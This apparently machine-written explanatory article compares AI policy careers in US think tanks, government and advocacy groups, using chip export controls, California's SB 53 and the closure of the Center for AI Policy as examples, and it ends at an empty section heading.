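# Choosing between think tanks, government service and advocacy groups in AI policy careers

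## What do think tanks, government offices and advocacy groups do in AI policy?

AI policy is the laws, regulations, spending decisions and informal arrangements that governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, people who want to work on it outside the AI companies mostly choose between three kinds of employer. A think tank researches policy questions and tries to get policymakers to use its findings. Government makes the decisions and carries them out. An advocacy group presses decision makers or the public to support particular policies. People often move between the three, so a newcomer's choice is usually not permanent.

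Much of the published guidance on this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. It wants more people to work in AI policy, and its *AI policy and strategy research* discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Coefficient Giving also supports several of the organisations that 80,000 Hours recommends. These interests are more of a problem for its advice than for its descriptions of what each type of organisation does.

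### Think tanks

Members of Congress and senior officials cover too many subjects to think for long about any one of them, but think tank staff have the time. Washington has more than a hundred think tanks, whose staff write reports, brief officials, testify at hearings and talk to journalists. Much of the persuading happens in private briefings or over coffee. Many of the jobs are not in research. For example, the staff of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, include a translation manager, a software engineer and a financial operations manager.

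Scholars of American think tanks sort them into three types. In a "university without students", researchers set their own agendas and raise money for them from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. A contract research organisation is funded mainly by government contracts, each to answer a narrow question for an agency. An advocacy tank is funded by philanthropy and promotes a specific agenda, so its research tends to support a conclusion it already holds. These types are rough, and some of the organisations that matter most for AI fit them better than others.

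RAND comes closest to being a pure contract researcher. It began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report revenue of $555.7 million for the year to September 2025. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million of that, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the American share. RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that carry out studies for the government. RAND says its clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics, and it does not advocate for specific policies.

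Its AI centre, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, works differently. Researchers there study how to secure the most advanced AI systems, how governments might use control over computing power as a policy tool, and how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. RAND describes much of this research as independently initiated and supported by donors, so joining the centre is something like joining a university without students inside a contractor. Programmes within a large think tank commonly differ in this way, and the choice of programme can matter more than the choice of think tank.

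CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, but it is closest to a "university without students" because its staff do policy research and very little teaching. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it opened in 2019 and quickly became the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy. It specialises in data, much of it in Chinese. In 2025 one team analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to learn how China's commercial companies and its military work together. Others tracked AI legislation, studied the labour market for AI talent and ran a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research. CSET's *Who We Are* lists nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, and the centre translates foreign documents on AI into English for anyone who asks.

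The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy. It is much smaller than RAND, with 2024 revenue of about $14.1 million according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site. CNAS treats AI as a national security subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes a project that draws on four of its programmes and produces public reports and briefs with recommendations. Coefficient Giving funds the project. This also looks like the university model, though CNAS has the declared purpose of extending America's lead in AI. When it expanded the project in December 2025, CNAS (2025) hired a senior fellow who had led AI policy in a State Department technology office.

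The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is the hardest to classify. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* calls it a nonpartisan think tank, and it covers some of the same subjects as the other three: security at the frontier of AI, policy on computing power, and competition between the United States and China. But 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* leaves it out of the "traditional DC think tanks" and groups it with organisations that produce policy research and train people. It trains newcomers through a fellowship, described in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, in which they work under an expert mentor on tasks such as reviewing draft legislation or preparing technical guidelines. By type it is nearest to the university without students, although its fellows are somewhat like students.

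### Government

Think tanks and advocacy groups can only persuade. Government offices hold the legal powers, and they hold different ones.

- **The White House** sets priorities for the rest of the executive branch and can act within days by executive order, though an order cannot override a law. About 2,000 people work there. As 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes them, the offices that matter most for AI are the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' budgets and regulations and has shaped how they buy and use AI, and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy.
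- **Federal agencies** turn laws and orders into working rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad and to whom. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that make deceptive claims about AI products, and the Department of Defense decides how the military uses the technology.
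- **Congress** passes binding national laws, sets the federal budget and checks on the agencies through hearings and subpoenas. A bill on its own rarely passes. Most policy changes travel inside something that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.
- **State governments** often move faster. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI developers publish their plans for avoiding catastrophic harm, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Congress can often override state law, and in 2025 it considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, until the Senate threw the idea out by 99 votes to 1.

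The main division within the executive branch is between political appointees and civil servants. The president's administration chooses the appointees, who set direction and usually leave when it does. There are roughly 4,000 of them in a workforce of about three million, and the most senior need Senate approval. Civil servants are hired on merit, serve whichever party is in power and do most of the drafting, testing and enforcement. The law requires their posts to be nonpartisan, but 80,000 Hours notes that some analysts argue recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into the hiring. Even in the White House, only about one employee in ten is an appointee, and all staff there have to advance the administration's policies regardless of their own views.

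In Congress, personal staff work for a single senator or representative. They answer constituents' letters, manage the member's diary, write speeches and follow perhaps a dozen subjects, of which AI may be one. Committee staff work for one of the committees that examine bills in a particular field, and they write more of the legislation. Every bill has to get through a committee, which can amend it ("mark it up") or let it die. Almost all jobs on both kinds of staff belong to one party or the other.

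### Advocacy groups

Advocates work out who makes a given decision and whom that person listens to. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* quotes one practitioner as saying that advocates must be "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". They meet legislators and their aides, build coalitions with groups that want the same thing for other reasons, get voters to telephone their representatives, and write for the public. The coalition against the ten-year ban on state AI laws included child safety campaigners, artists and state officials as well as AI safety groups.

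Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), founded in late 2023 by former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, is a current example. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* describes the group's aim as helping policymakers build rules for AI that protect the public while innovation continues. The group's work covers present harms, national security and emerging risks. It works with both parties and takes no money from for-profit corporations. It also lobbies, which means asking legislators or their staff, directly or through the public, to support or oppose specific legislation. In the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 of lobbying expenses to the Senate and named two lobbyists, both former Senate aides. It has since added a political action committee, a fund for election spending, and ARI PAC (2026)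 filed a report ahead of New York's June 2026 primary.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) worked in Washington from 2023 to 2025 to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. Its staff drafted model legislation and took it to congressional offices.

Jobs in advocacy groups look more like jobs in politics than in research. A government affairs lead builds relationships with congressional and agency staff and asks them for things. At ARI, Doug Calidas does this job and also leads the development of the group's policy positions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Doug Calidas*. A counsel drafts and reviews bill text and makes sure the organisation follows the law. A communications adviser turns positions into press releases, posts and lines that a legislator can repeat. An organising director recruits volunteers, plans protests or call-in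 campaigns and builds the mailing lists needed for them.

### The tax code and the blurred line

The firmest boundary between research and campaigning comes from tax law. Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers educational and charitable bodies. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in return the organisation accepts strict limits on lobbying and election work. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, can lobby freely and support politicians, but its donors get no deduction.

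The limits on 501(c)(3) organisations apply to lobbying, which is only one way to influence policy. A researcher at one can publish a study of chip smuggling, explain it to a Senate committee or advise an agency on how to catch smugglers. Asking a senator to vote for an anti-smuggling bill is lobbying, and the organisation can do only a little of it.

Many groups want both the deductible gifts and the freedom to lobby, so they set up one organisation of each kind. ARI is a 501(c)(4). It has a 501(c)(3) sister called CRI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* assigns the lobbying and political work to ARI and the research, issue promotion and educational programmes to CRI. A job advert from such a pair deserves a careful look, because the two halves offer quite different work under nearly the same management. (The arrangement is an old one. The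 Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left both have lobbying affiliates.)

Heritage and the Center for American Progress also show why tax status does not determine what kind of organisation a group is. Both publish policy analysis and campaign for the outcomes they prefer, and people call both of them think tanks. They fit the scholars' third type. AI organisations are just as hard to classify. 80,000 Hours lists the Secure AI Project under research nonprofits but describes it in the same line as advocating for AI safety policy. Researchers at less partisan organisations also take public positions on bills. When Congress was considering the ban on state AI laws, three CSET analysts wrote in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, that by passing it Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot". An advocate could have written the same sentence,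 but advocates and researchers spend the rest of their working week differently.

### One week on chip exports

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in 2026 all three kinds of employer were working on how to tighten these restrictions. In May the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to strengthen enforcement against smuggling, but the House had not yet voted on it. The following week might have gone like this.

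A fellow at a think tank such as CSET spends most of her week on a single paper. She and a data scientist search Chinese military purchasing records for mentions of American chips, and she comments on a junior analyst's draft. On Thursday she briefs the staff of a House committee on what the records show, then takes a call from a reporter. These are roughly the duties in CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead* job description, under which fellows lead research projects, brief policymakers and manage analysts. If the aides ask whether a bill would work, she can tell them what her evidence suggests, but she does not go from office to office asking for votes.

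A civil servant at the Bureau of Industry and Security judges licence applications and is fixing a draft rule, because a company's lawyers have found two ways to read its definition of a controlled chip. He takes no public position on the bill, but his superior, a political appointee, wants a page by Wednesday on whether the bureau could enforce it with its present staff. More senior officials make the larger decisions. That June the administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies located outside mainland China, a decision that the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) welcomed, and civil servants had to implement it. Across town, a staffer on the chairman's committee is seeking supporters for a different bill, which the chairman had introduced in April. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export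 Standards* (2026) presents it as a way to set an objective standard for what American firms may sell to China.

The government affairs lead at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spends the week working toward a vote in the House. The group publishes a statement urging the House to move quickly, as it did in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. She then meets with a Republican office about China and a Democratic one, perhaps about keeping a corporate lobby in check. Between meetings, she looks for allies who carry weight with undecided lawmakers. ARI did this for an earlier chip bill, when its *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* publicised an appeal from former security officials. One of them was David Feith, formerly of the National Security Council. In June 2026, Feith argued for export controls again before the Senate Banking Committee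 in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), this time as a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

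## Which of the three has the most influence on AI policy?

Government has the most influence, since only legislators and officials can make binding decisions. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip export rules in October 2022, and all three kinds of employer were working on them in 2026. But a career choice depends on what one more person adds, and one more person may change less at a large agency than at an advocacy group with ten staff. Since 2025, some advocates have argued that their own work most needs more people. Looking at how each job has changed policy so far makes that argument easier to judge.

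### Government

In October 2022, US officials used regulation, without a new law, to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The first Trump administration had blacklisted particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei, but the new rules covered whole categories of technology. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank on security and foreign policy, treats them as a landmark in US-China relations. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rules also cut off the software and machinery for making such chips, and the components of that machinery.

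80,000 Hours thinks people inside government often do the scarcer work, because implementation (settling the details, negotiating between agencies, drafting language that holds up) is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. The chip rules support this view. About a year after issuing them, the bureau had to revise them to close several loopholes that, according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, had weakened them. The Biden administration later produced some 200 pages of further rules. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, a discussion among chip-policy analysts, one critic complained of "numerous billion-dollar loopholes within hours of release". Everyone involved already had the idea of restricting chips but lacked a text that company lawyers could not get round.

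80,000 Hours' own example is weaker. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was taking over. That looks more like a failure to foresee the problem, which better drafting would not have fixed.

Executive decisions are quick to make but can be undone quickly too. The last of Biden's chip restrictions, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have put limits and licensing requirements on exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it, as ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) recounts.

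Laws last longer. 80,000 Hours offers three rules of thumb for people who want to work on them in Congress. Other things being equal, a Senate office matters more than a House office, a committee more than a member's personal office, and the majority party more than the minority. There are only 100 senators, and any one of them can stall a bill or demand concessions. Every bill has to get past a committee, and the majority chairs the committees and decides which bills come to a vote. 80,000 Hours adds that an office's culture and the person's role in it matter greatly, and that only current or former staff can really describe them.

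The rule about the majority will favor Democratic staff from January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses, and the other two rules will stay the same. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms. Democratic committee staff will plan the hearings, draft the subpoenas and help choose which AI bills advance, while Republican staff will mostly respond. But a majority has less power than usual when the other party holds the White House. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a Democratic staffer who wants a law and not just a hearing will need the support of either the president or many Republicans. Republican staff who can persuade their members will therefore still have considerable influence, and the political appointees in the agencies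 will still be Trump's.

Government's powers also mean that its mistakes can do more harm. 80,000 Hours sees a higher risk of accidental harm here than in most other AI governance work, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. The Diffusion Rule was dropped quickly, but that took a change of president. A staffer might tie AI safety to one political camp, so that the other dismisses it, or help pass a weak measure that persuades people the risk is under control.

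### Think tanks

The case for restricting chips came partly from outside government. CSET, which started with money from Coefficient Giving, took up export controls early, publishing recommendations by Carrick Flynn in February 2020. That September its founding director, Jason Matheny, urged the House Budget Committee to support joint controls with allies on the equipment for making advanced chips. In March 2021 Saif Khan, who had written repeatedly on the subject for CSET, made a similar case to the Senate. CSET researchers also found that the Chinese military relied on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips, which gave reason to expect that controls would hurt it. By the time the October 2022 rules appeared, Khan and Matheny had both worked in the White House.

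How much credit CSET deserves is hard to say. The boldest claims come from left-wing critics of the export controls, who wanted to show that a small network had steered the administration. A national commission on AI, which included Matheny, was recommending that America stay well ahead of China in chips, and officials had their own military reasons to act. The government also took only part of CSET's advice. CSET's people kept arguing for action alongside allies, and CSET fellows Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf proposed a new export control regime among "techno-democracies", but Washington acted alone first and brought in Japan and the Netherlands afterwards. The record shows at most that CSET had the research ready, and people who could explain it, when an administration wanted to act.

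Much think tank work is even harder to trace. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technology experts into public service, interviewed Todd Moss, a former State Department official who runs an energy think tank, for *How to shape policy from outside government*. Moss said that most of his policy work consists of one- and two-page memos, each written to get a particular person to take a particular action. He never publishes them, because he wants the policymaker to see the change as their own. At an earlier think tank he had written papers full of regression tables, but he never saw a regression table in government.

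Moss's best-known success took several conversations. He and a colleague, Ben Leo, had a plan for what became the US Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in poorer countries. They first pitched it to Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who told them it was a terrible idea and explained why. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation Corker's aide was suggesting improvements.

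Such successes are rare. Moss says "the failure rate is huge" and compares the work to venture capital, where a few bets have to pay for all the others. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, is quoted by 80,000 Hours as saying that if the test is getting policy implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time". Both men made careers in think tanks, so they had little reason to disparage them.

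The private memos are hard for a job-seeker to judge, because an outsider cannot tell whether they had any effect. Moss suggests asking an interviewer what they hoped to achieve with a particular op-ed. Some will name a Senate aide who called and a provision that changed, while others will admit that nothing happened.

### Advocacy groups

Private persuasion may not be enough when a policy has powerful opponents. In response to Moss's interview, one reader said that nationwide protests by German patients with long Covid and a related illness were crucial to winning a research programme worth €50 million a year. AI companies are powerful opponents of AI safety bills, and the fullest test so far of what advocates can do against them took place in California.

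In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models before release and made them liable for certain harms. Encode AI, a youth-led campaign group, and the Secure AI Project helped get it through the legislature over fierce industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months after its introduction and set up a panel to recommend a different approach.

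The panel suggested transparency and protection for whistleblowers. According to 80,000 Hours, those ideas gave Wiener a template and political credibility for a second bill, SB 53. His office and the sponsoring groups had a placeholder bill in the legislature by January 2025. The groups brought the coalition and policy work from the first bill, which let the new one move fast. Wiener's office made the concessions, limiting the bill to the largest companies and dropping the requirement for outside audits. The governor's staff largely stayed out until August, then brokered the final terms, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

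80,000 Hours says advocates played a crucial role, though it tells this story in an article encouraging people to become advocates. They lost the campaign for the stronger bill, SB 1047, and the bill that passed, SB 53, followed an outline from the governor's own panel. But Newsom created that panel as his alternative to SB 1047, so without the first campaign there would probably have been no panel and SB 53 would not have passed, at least not so soon.

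The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) has fewer demonstrated results in Congress. After it ran out of money in 2025, a former researcher there published an account of its record. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases. Its eight briefings reached more than 150 staffers. The former researcher writes that "we don't really know" whether any of this had an impact.

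The edits are the best evidence of influence, since somebody changed a text because of CAIP. But a draft bill is many steps from becoming law, and Congress never passed the licensing system for advanced AI that CAIP mainly wanted. The number of meetings measures only effort, and 406 meetings in two years average less than one for each of the 535 congressional offices.

### Policy windows

The former researcher's main defence of CAIP is that it was building relationships that would count at a critical moment later. People in Washington call such a moment a policy window, which is a period, often after a crisis, when a stalled change becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed meat safety laws in 1906, four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the meatpacking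 industry.

Nobody can choose when a policy window opens, so the useful work comes earlier. When COVID-19 arrived, people who had spent years on biosecurity quickly became advisers on major decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* therefore advises readers to become the person officials consult when they start to act on an issue, and to avoid long qualifications such as PhDs if they expect the key decisions within a few years. This applies to all three jobs. A think tank can have its analysis finished, an advocacy group can have a coalition and a draft bill, and a White House official can have an order ready to sign.

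A crisis may not be enough to persuade officials, however. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that spends much of its time on advocacy. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he describes meeting ministers' advisers after Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn governments' attention to AI. The advisers took the risk of cyberattacks more seriously, but their concern didn't extend to other risks, and some asked whether it was all hype. He concludes that officials need to understand the larger risks before a crisis in order to respond well to it.

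### Are there too few advocates?

Jason Green-Lowe, who led CAIP, tried in 2025 to measure how many people do this persuading in the United States. He used the websites of relevant organisations, and some information from LinkedIn, to count people who worked on AI governance and seemed to favour some form of it. He classed people with job titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and those with titles such as "communications director" or "government relations associate" as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and organisations that mainly recruit or raise funds. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

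Green-Lowe thinks this ratio is the wrong way round. He distinguishes core staff, who do the central task, from support staff, who help them do it better. A full-time surveyor makes sense for a building crew of a thousand, but not for a crew of two. Advocates, in his view, are the builders, because they press for the rules that would change AI companies' incentives. Many researchers are several steps further from the central task than a surveyor is. A paper that sorts AI risks into categories might help someone criticise a proposal, which might help someone else draft a better bill, which an advocate might then take to Congress. With fewer than 60 advocates to take that last step, little of the research's benefit is realised.

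He allows for researchers who also do some advocacy. Suppose that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on it, the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs, and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. Moving that time from research to advocacy subtracts 20 full-time researchers and adds the equivalent of 10 advocates. That leaves about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly 3 to 1.

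There are good reasons to be wary of these figures. Green-Lowe did not publish his list, because some organisations prefer a low profile, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people. He did offer to show the list to people with a specific question. Job titles also hide mixed work, since a CSET fellow may spend part of the week briefing a House committee. And Green-Lowe was raising money for CAIP, whose case for funding was that advocates were scarce. But not all of his choices favoured his conclusion. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group, and counting them as researchers would have raised the ratio to about 4 to 1. He also left out CAIP's own ten people, and counting them all as advocates would have lowered it to about 3 to 1. Roughly three or four researchers per advocate seems believable.

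The argument Green-Lowe builds on this is less secure. He says the most central work happens in government, where people write and enforce the rules, and that advocacy is one step removed. Yet he leaves government staff out of the count because they are not supposed to advocate for particular policies. If the largest team belongs on the most central task, his argument favours a job in government at least as much as one in advocacy.

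The argument also depends on how useful the next piece of research would be, which a headcount can't measure. A researcher who made 56 advocates each 2% more effective would add slightly more than a 57th advocate. Green-Lowe would answer that most papers help far less than this, and for abstract papers he is probably right. But some research reaches officials without going through advocates, as CSET's work on chips did. Even if the field as a whole should shift toward advocacy, it wouldn't follow that a particular person should, since that person may be an excellent analyst and a poor lobbyist.

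Segerie repeats the 3.6 figure and wants to see one advocate per researcher, or even three. He warns that he has "skin in this game" and knows the United States less well than Europe. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem here. He also cites a study of doorstep canvassing in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes very little, by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that a single meeting achieves almost nothing and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. If that is true, CAIP needed either many more staff or a much shorter list of offices.

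Some replies to Segerie's post challenged his evidence. He had searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter used an AI model to search by meaning instead and found 108 submissions, or 7%, that mentioned loss of control over AI or something close to it. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but answered that fewer than 1% of submissions discussed extinction or anything comparable.

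Other commenters questioned whether enough is known to start campaigning. One doubted that today's best safety practices would be sufficient even if companies followed them. Another worried that advocates might win rules based on current safety tests, and that new systems that keep learning after release would then make those tests obsolete. Segerie replied that governments would find out whether current practices work by enforcing them. This is a reasonable answer for measures such as incident reporting, which produce information however the technology changes, but a weaker one for rules that write a particular test into law. A professional advocate agreed with Segerie overall but defended research into which messages persuade which audiences, because it makes each hour of advocacy more effective. Segerie also wants more of this research.

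Both Segerie and 80,000 Hours also point to a survey of AI safety leaders from February 2026. Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, could each name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, while only 15% chose technical safety research. These results reflect the views of one community. Only 59 people agreed to share their answers publicly, and one critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who already thought alike. The survey is also little help in judging think tanks, because "policy and governance" covers much of what their researchers do.

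## Who is trusted, and who is free to say what they think?

Credibility and independence are different, though career advice often merges them, and a job can offer one without the other. People are credible if others believe what they say, and independent if no employer or funder limits what they may conclude and say. A White House official has very little independence, yet company lawyers closely study what she says about chips. Congressional aides can ignore a blogger with no employer, even though he is free to write whatever he likes.

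### Government

Even a junior government employee speaks with the authority of the office. When a committee aide asks an agency for documents, the agency takes the request seriously because the committee's chairman could issue a subpoena. In return, the aide gives up speaking publicly for himself. For *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico asked several congressional offices in 2023 about staff whose salaries came from outside Congress. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator "is the decider of the policy", and the House Science Committee said its outside fellow worked under its policy staff to advance the committee's priorities.

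Staff can still argue in private, and much of the job is doing so. Todd Moss, who once worked at the State Department, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that on his first day his boss warned him that "the enemy is right here in the building". She meant that the hard part of making foreign policy is getting the parts of the American government to agree. Someone who loses an argument has to help carry out the decision anyway, or leave. Moss also thinks insiders have less freedom to think big than outsiders, though they are better judges of what is feasible.

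### Think tanks

A think tank has no legal powers, so it depends on a reputation for following the evidence. Opponents usually attack that reputation by asking who funds the think tank. In AI policy, the funder has often been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon fellowship, which places technology experts in these offices. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a fellow for AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

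Critics saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and they thought a licensing system would benefit large AI companies because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms such as biased systems and misinformation.

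Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. But in a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

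The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, later reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna's, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The article also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. This mix of placements and views makes it hard to argue that Horizon serves one party or enforces one creed. The funding better supports the criticism that a single donor had a large say in which subjects Congress got experts on. Zwetsloot's best reply is that Congress badly lacked such experts. He said he would prefer permanent government staff and hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

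RAND came under the same scrutiny. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. That September Matheny also joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Meanwhile Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had shown about 40 congressional staffers a plan for licensing advanced AI. In an email to a network of policy groups, he stressed that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. A second Politico article that year reported unease among RAND staff about such ties.

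RAND's spokesman said that Alstott's document was not yet final, that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. The grants equal less than 3% of RAND's revenue for the year to September 2025, so RAND could easily do without this donor, but a researcher whose programme depends on it might not be able to. Alstott's plan also shows that RAND's researchers have some room to advocate for specific measures themselves, even though RAND's policy is not to do so.

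CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the foundation gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. The article draws on government records about Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny, who had left CSET for the White House, borrowed Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government take experts on loan from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI companies were using such loans to steer policy from inside government.

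Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. CSET's spokesperson had answered the broader charge in 2023, telling Politico that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations.

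The records are less damaging than the headline suggests. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not covering his wages as it did for the Horizon fellows. CSET had also recommended chip controls in February 2020, before Anthropic existed. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. This is the more realistic worry about think tank money, because a foundation that can choose which research centres to create has no need to alter their reports. Moskovitz addressed one part of the problem in 2025 by moving his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

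Think tanks also differ in the freedom they promise their researchers. CSET promises freedom in choosing projects as well as in reaching conclusions, while RAND promises only the latter. CNAS told Politico that it takes no institutional positions, so its fellows can disagree with one another in public. It accepts money from a broad range of sources if the purpose fits its mission, and some of that money funds a particular person's work. In 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically to the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. An applicant to a younger organisation, such as IAPS, should ask who chooses the topics, who sees drafts and whether the organisation takes institutional positions.

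### Advocacy groups

Nobody expects an advocacy group to be neutral, so its staff can be open about what they want. CAIP said its mission was to urge Congress "directly and openly" to pass strong safety laws. But its staff could not publicly disagree with the bill they were promoting. Officials also tend to treat what any advocate says as one side's case.

Advocates therefore have to earn trust in other ways. In his 2025 fundraising appeal for CAIP, Green-Lowe wrote that congressional aides often asked what some other group thought of CAIP's proposals. Most offices want to back bills that can pass, so an advocate who can describe the opposition accurately is useful to them. CAIP also brought students from 14 universities to Washington to demonstrate AI risks. Green-Lowe reasoned that a coalition of 20 student groups is harder to dismiss than a single group, which looks naive. He admitted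 that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior aide, so his better evidence of trust was that senior staff met CAIP repeatedly and asked for its advice.

#### Why CAIP closed

An advocacy group with few donors can lose its funding quickly. CAIP received six-figure gifts in 2024. In 2025, Green-Lowe announced that traditional donors had turned CAIP down and that it would have to close unless it raised new money within 30 days. It closed that year.

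The former CAIP researcher who wrote about its record blamed the group as well as the donors. CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and many of the original team left soon after the first professionals arrived. It then hired too quickly, putting people in jobs that did not suit them and leaving gaps in technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. One of them had lost hope that Congress would pass major legislation in the next few years and was "not excited about our team".

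Donors also wanted advocacy groups to have outstanding leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Congress, because a clumsy advocate might make the issue partisan or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. While writing the account, the researcher stopped believing that funders opposed advocacy in general. Other advocacy groups had started without obvious funding problems, and several people familiar with the funders thought CAIP's difficulties were mainly due to its own shortcomings.

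The same account's best guess is that 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, but the researcher thought anything from 1% to 15% was plausible. Donors do not report every grant, and a broader definition of advocacy would raise the figure. The estimate was also made before a great deal of political money arrived in 2026.

#### ARI and the 2026 elections

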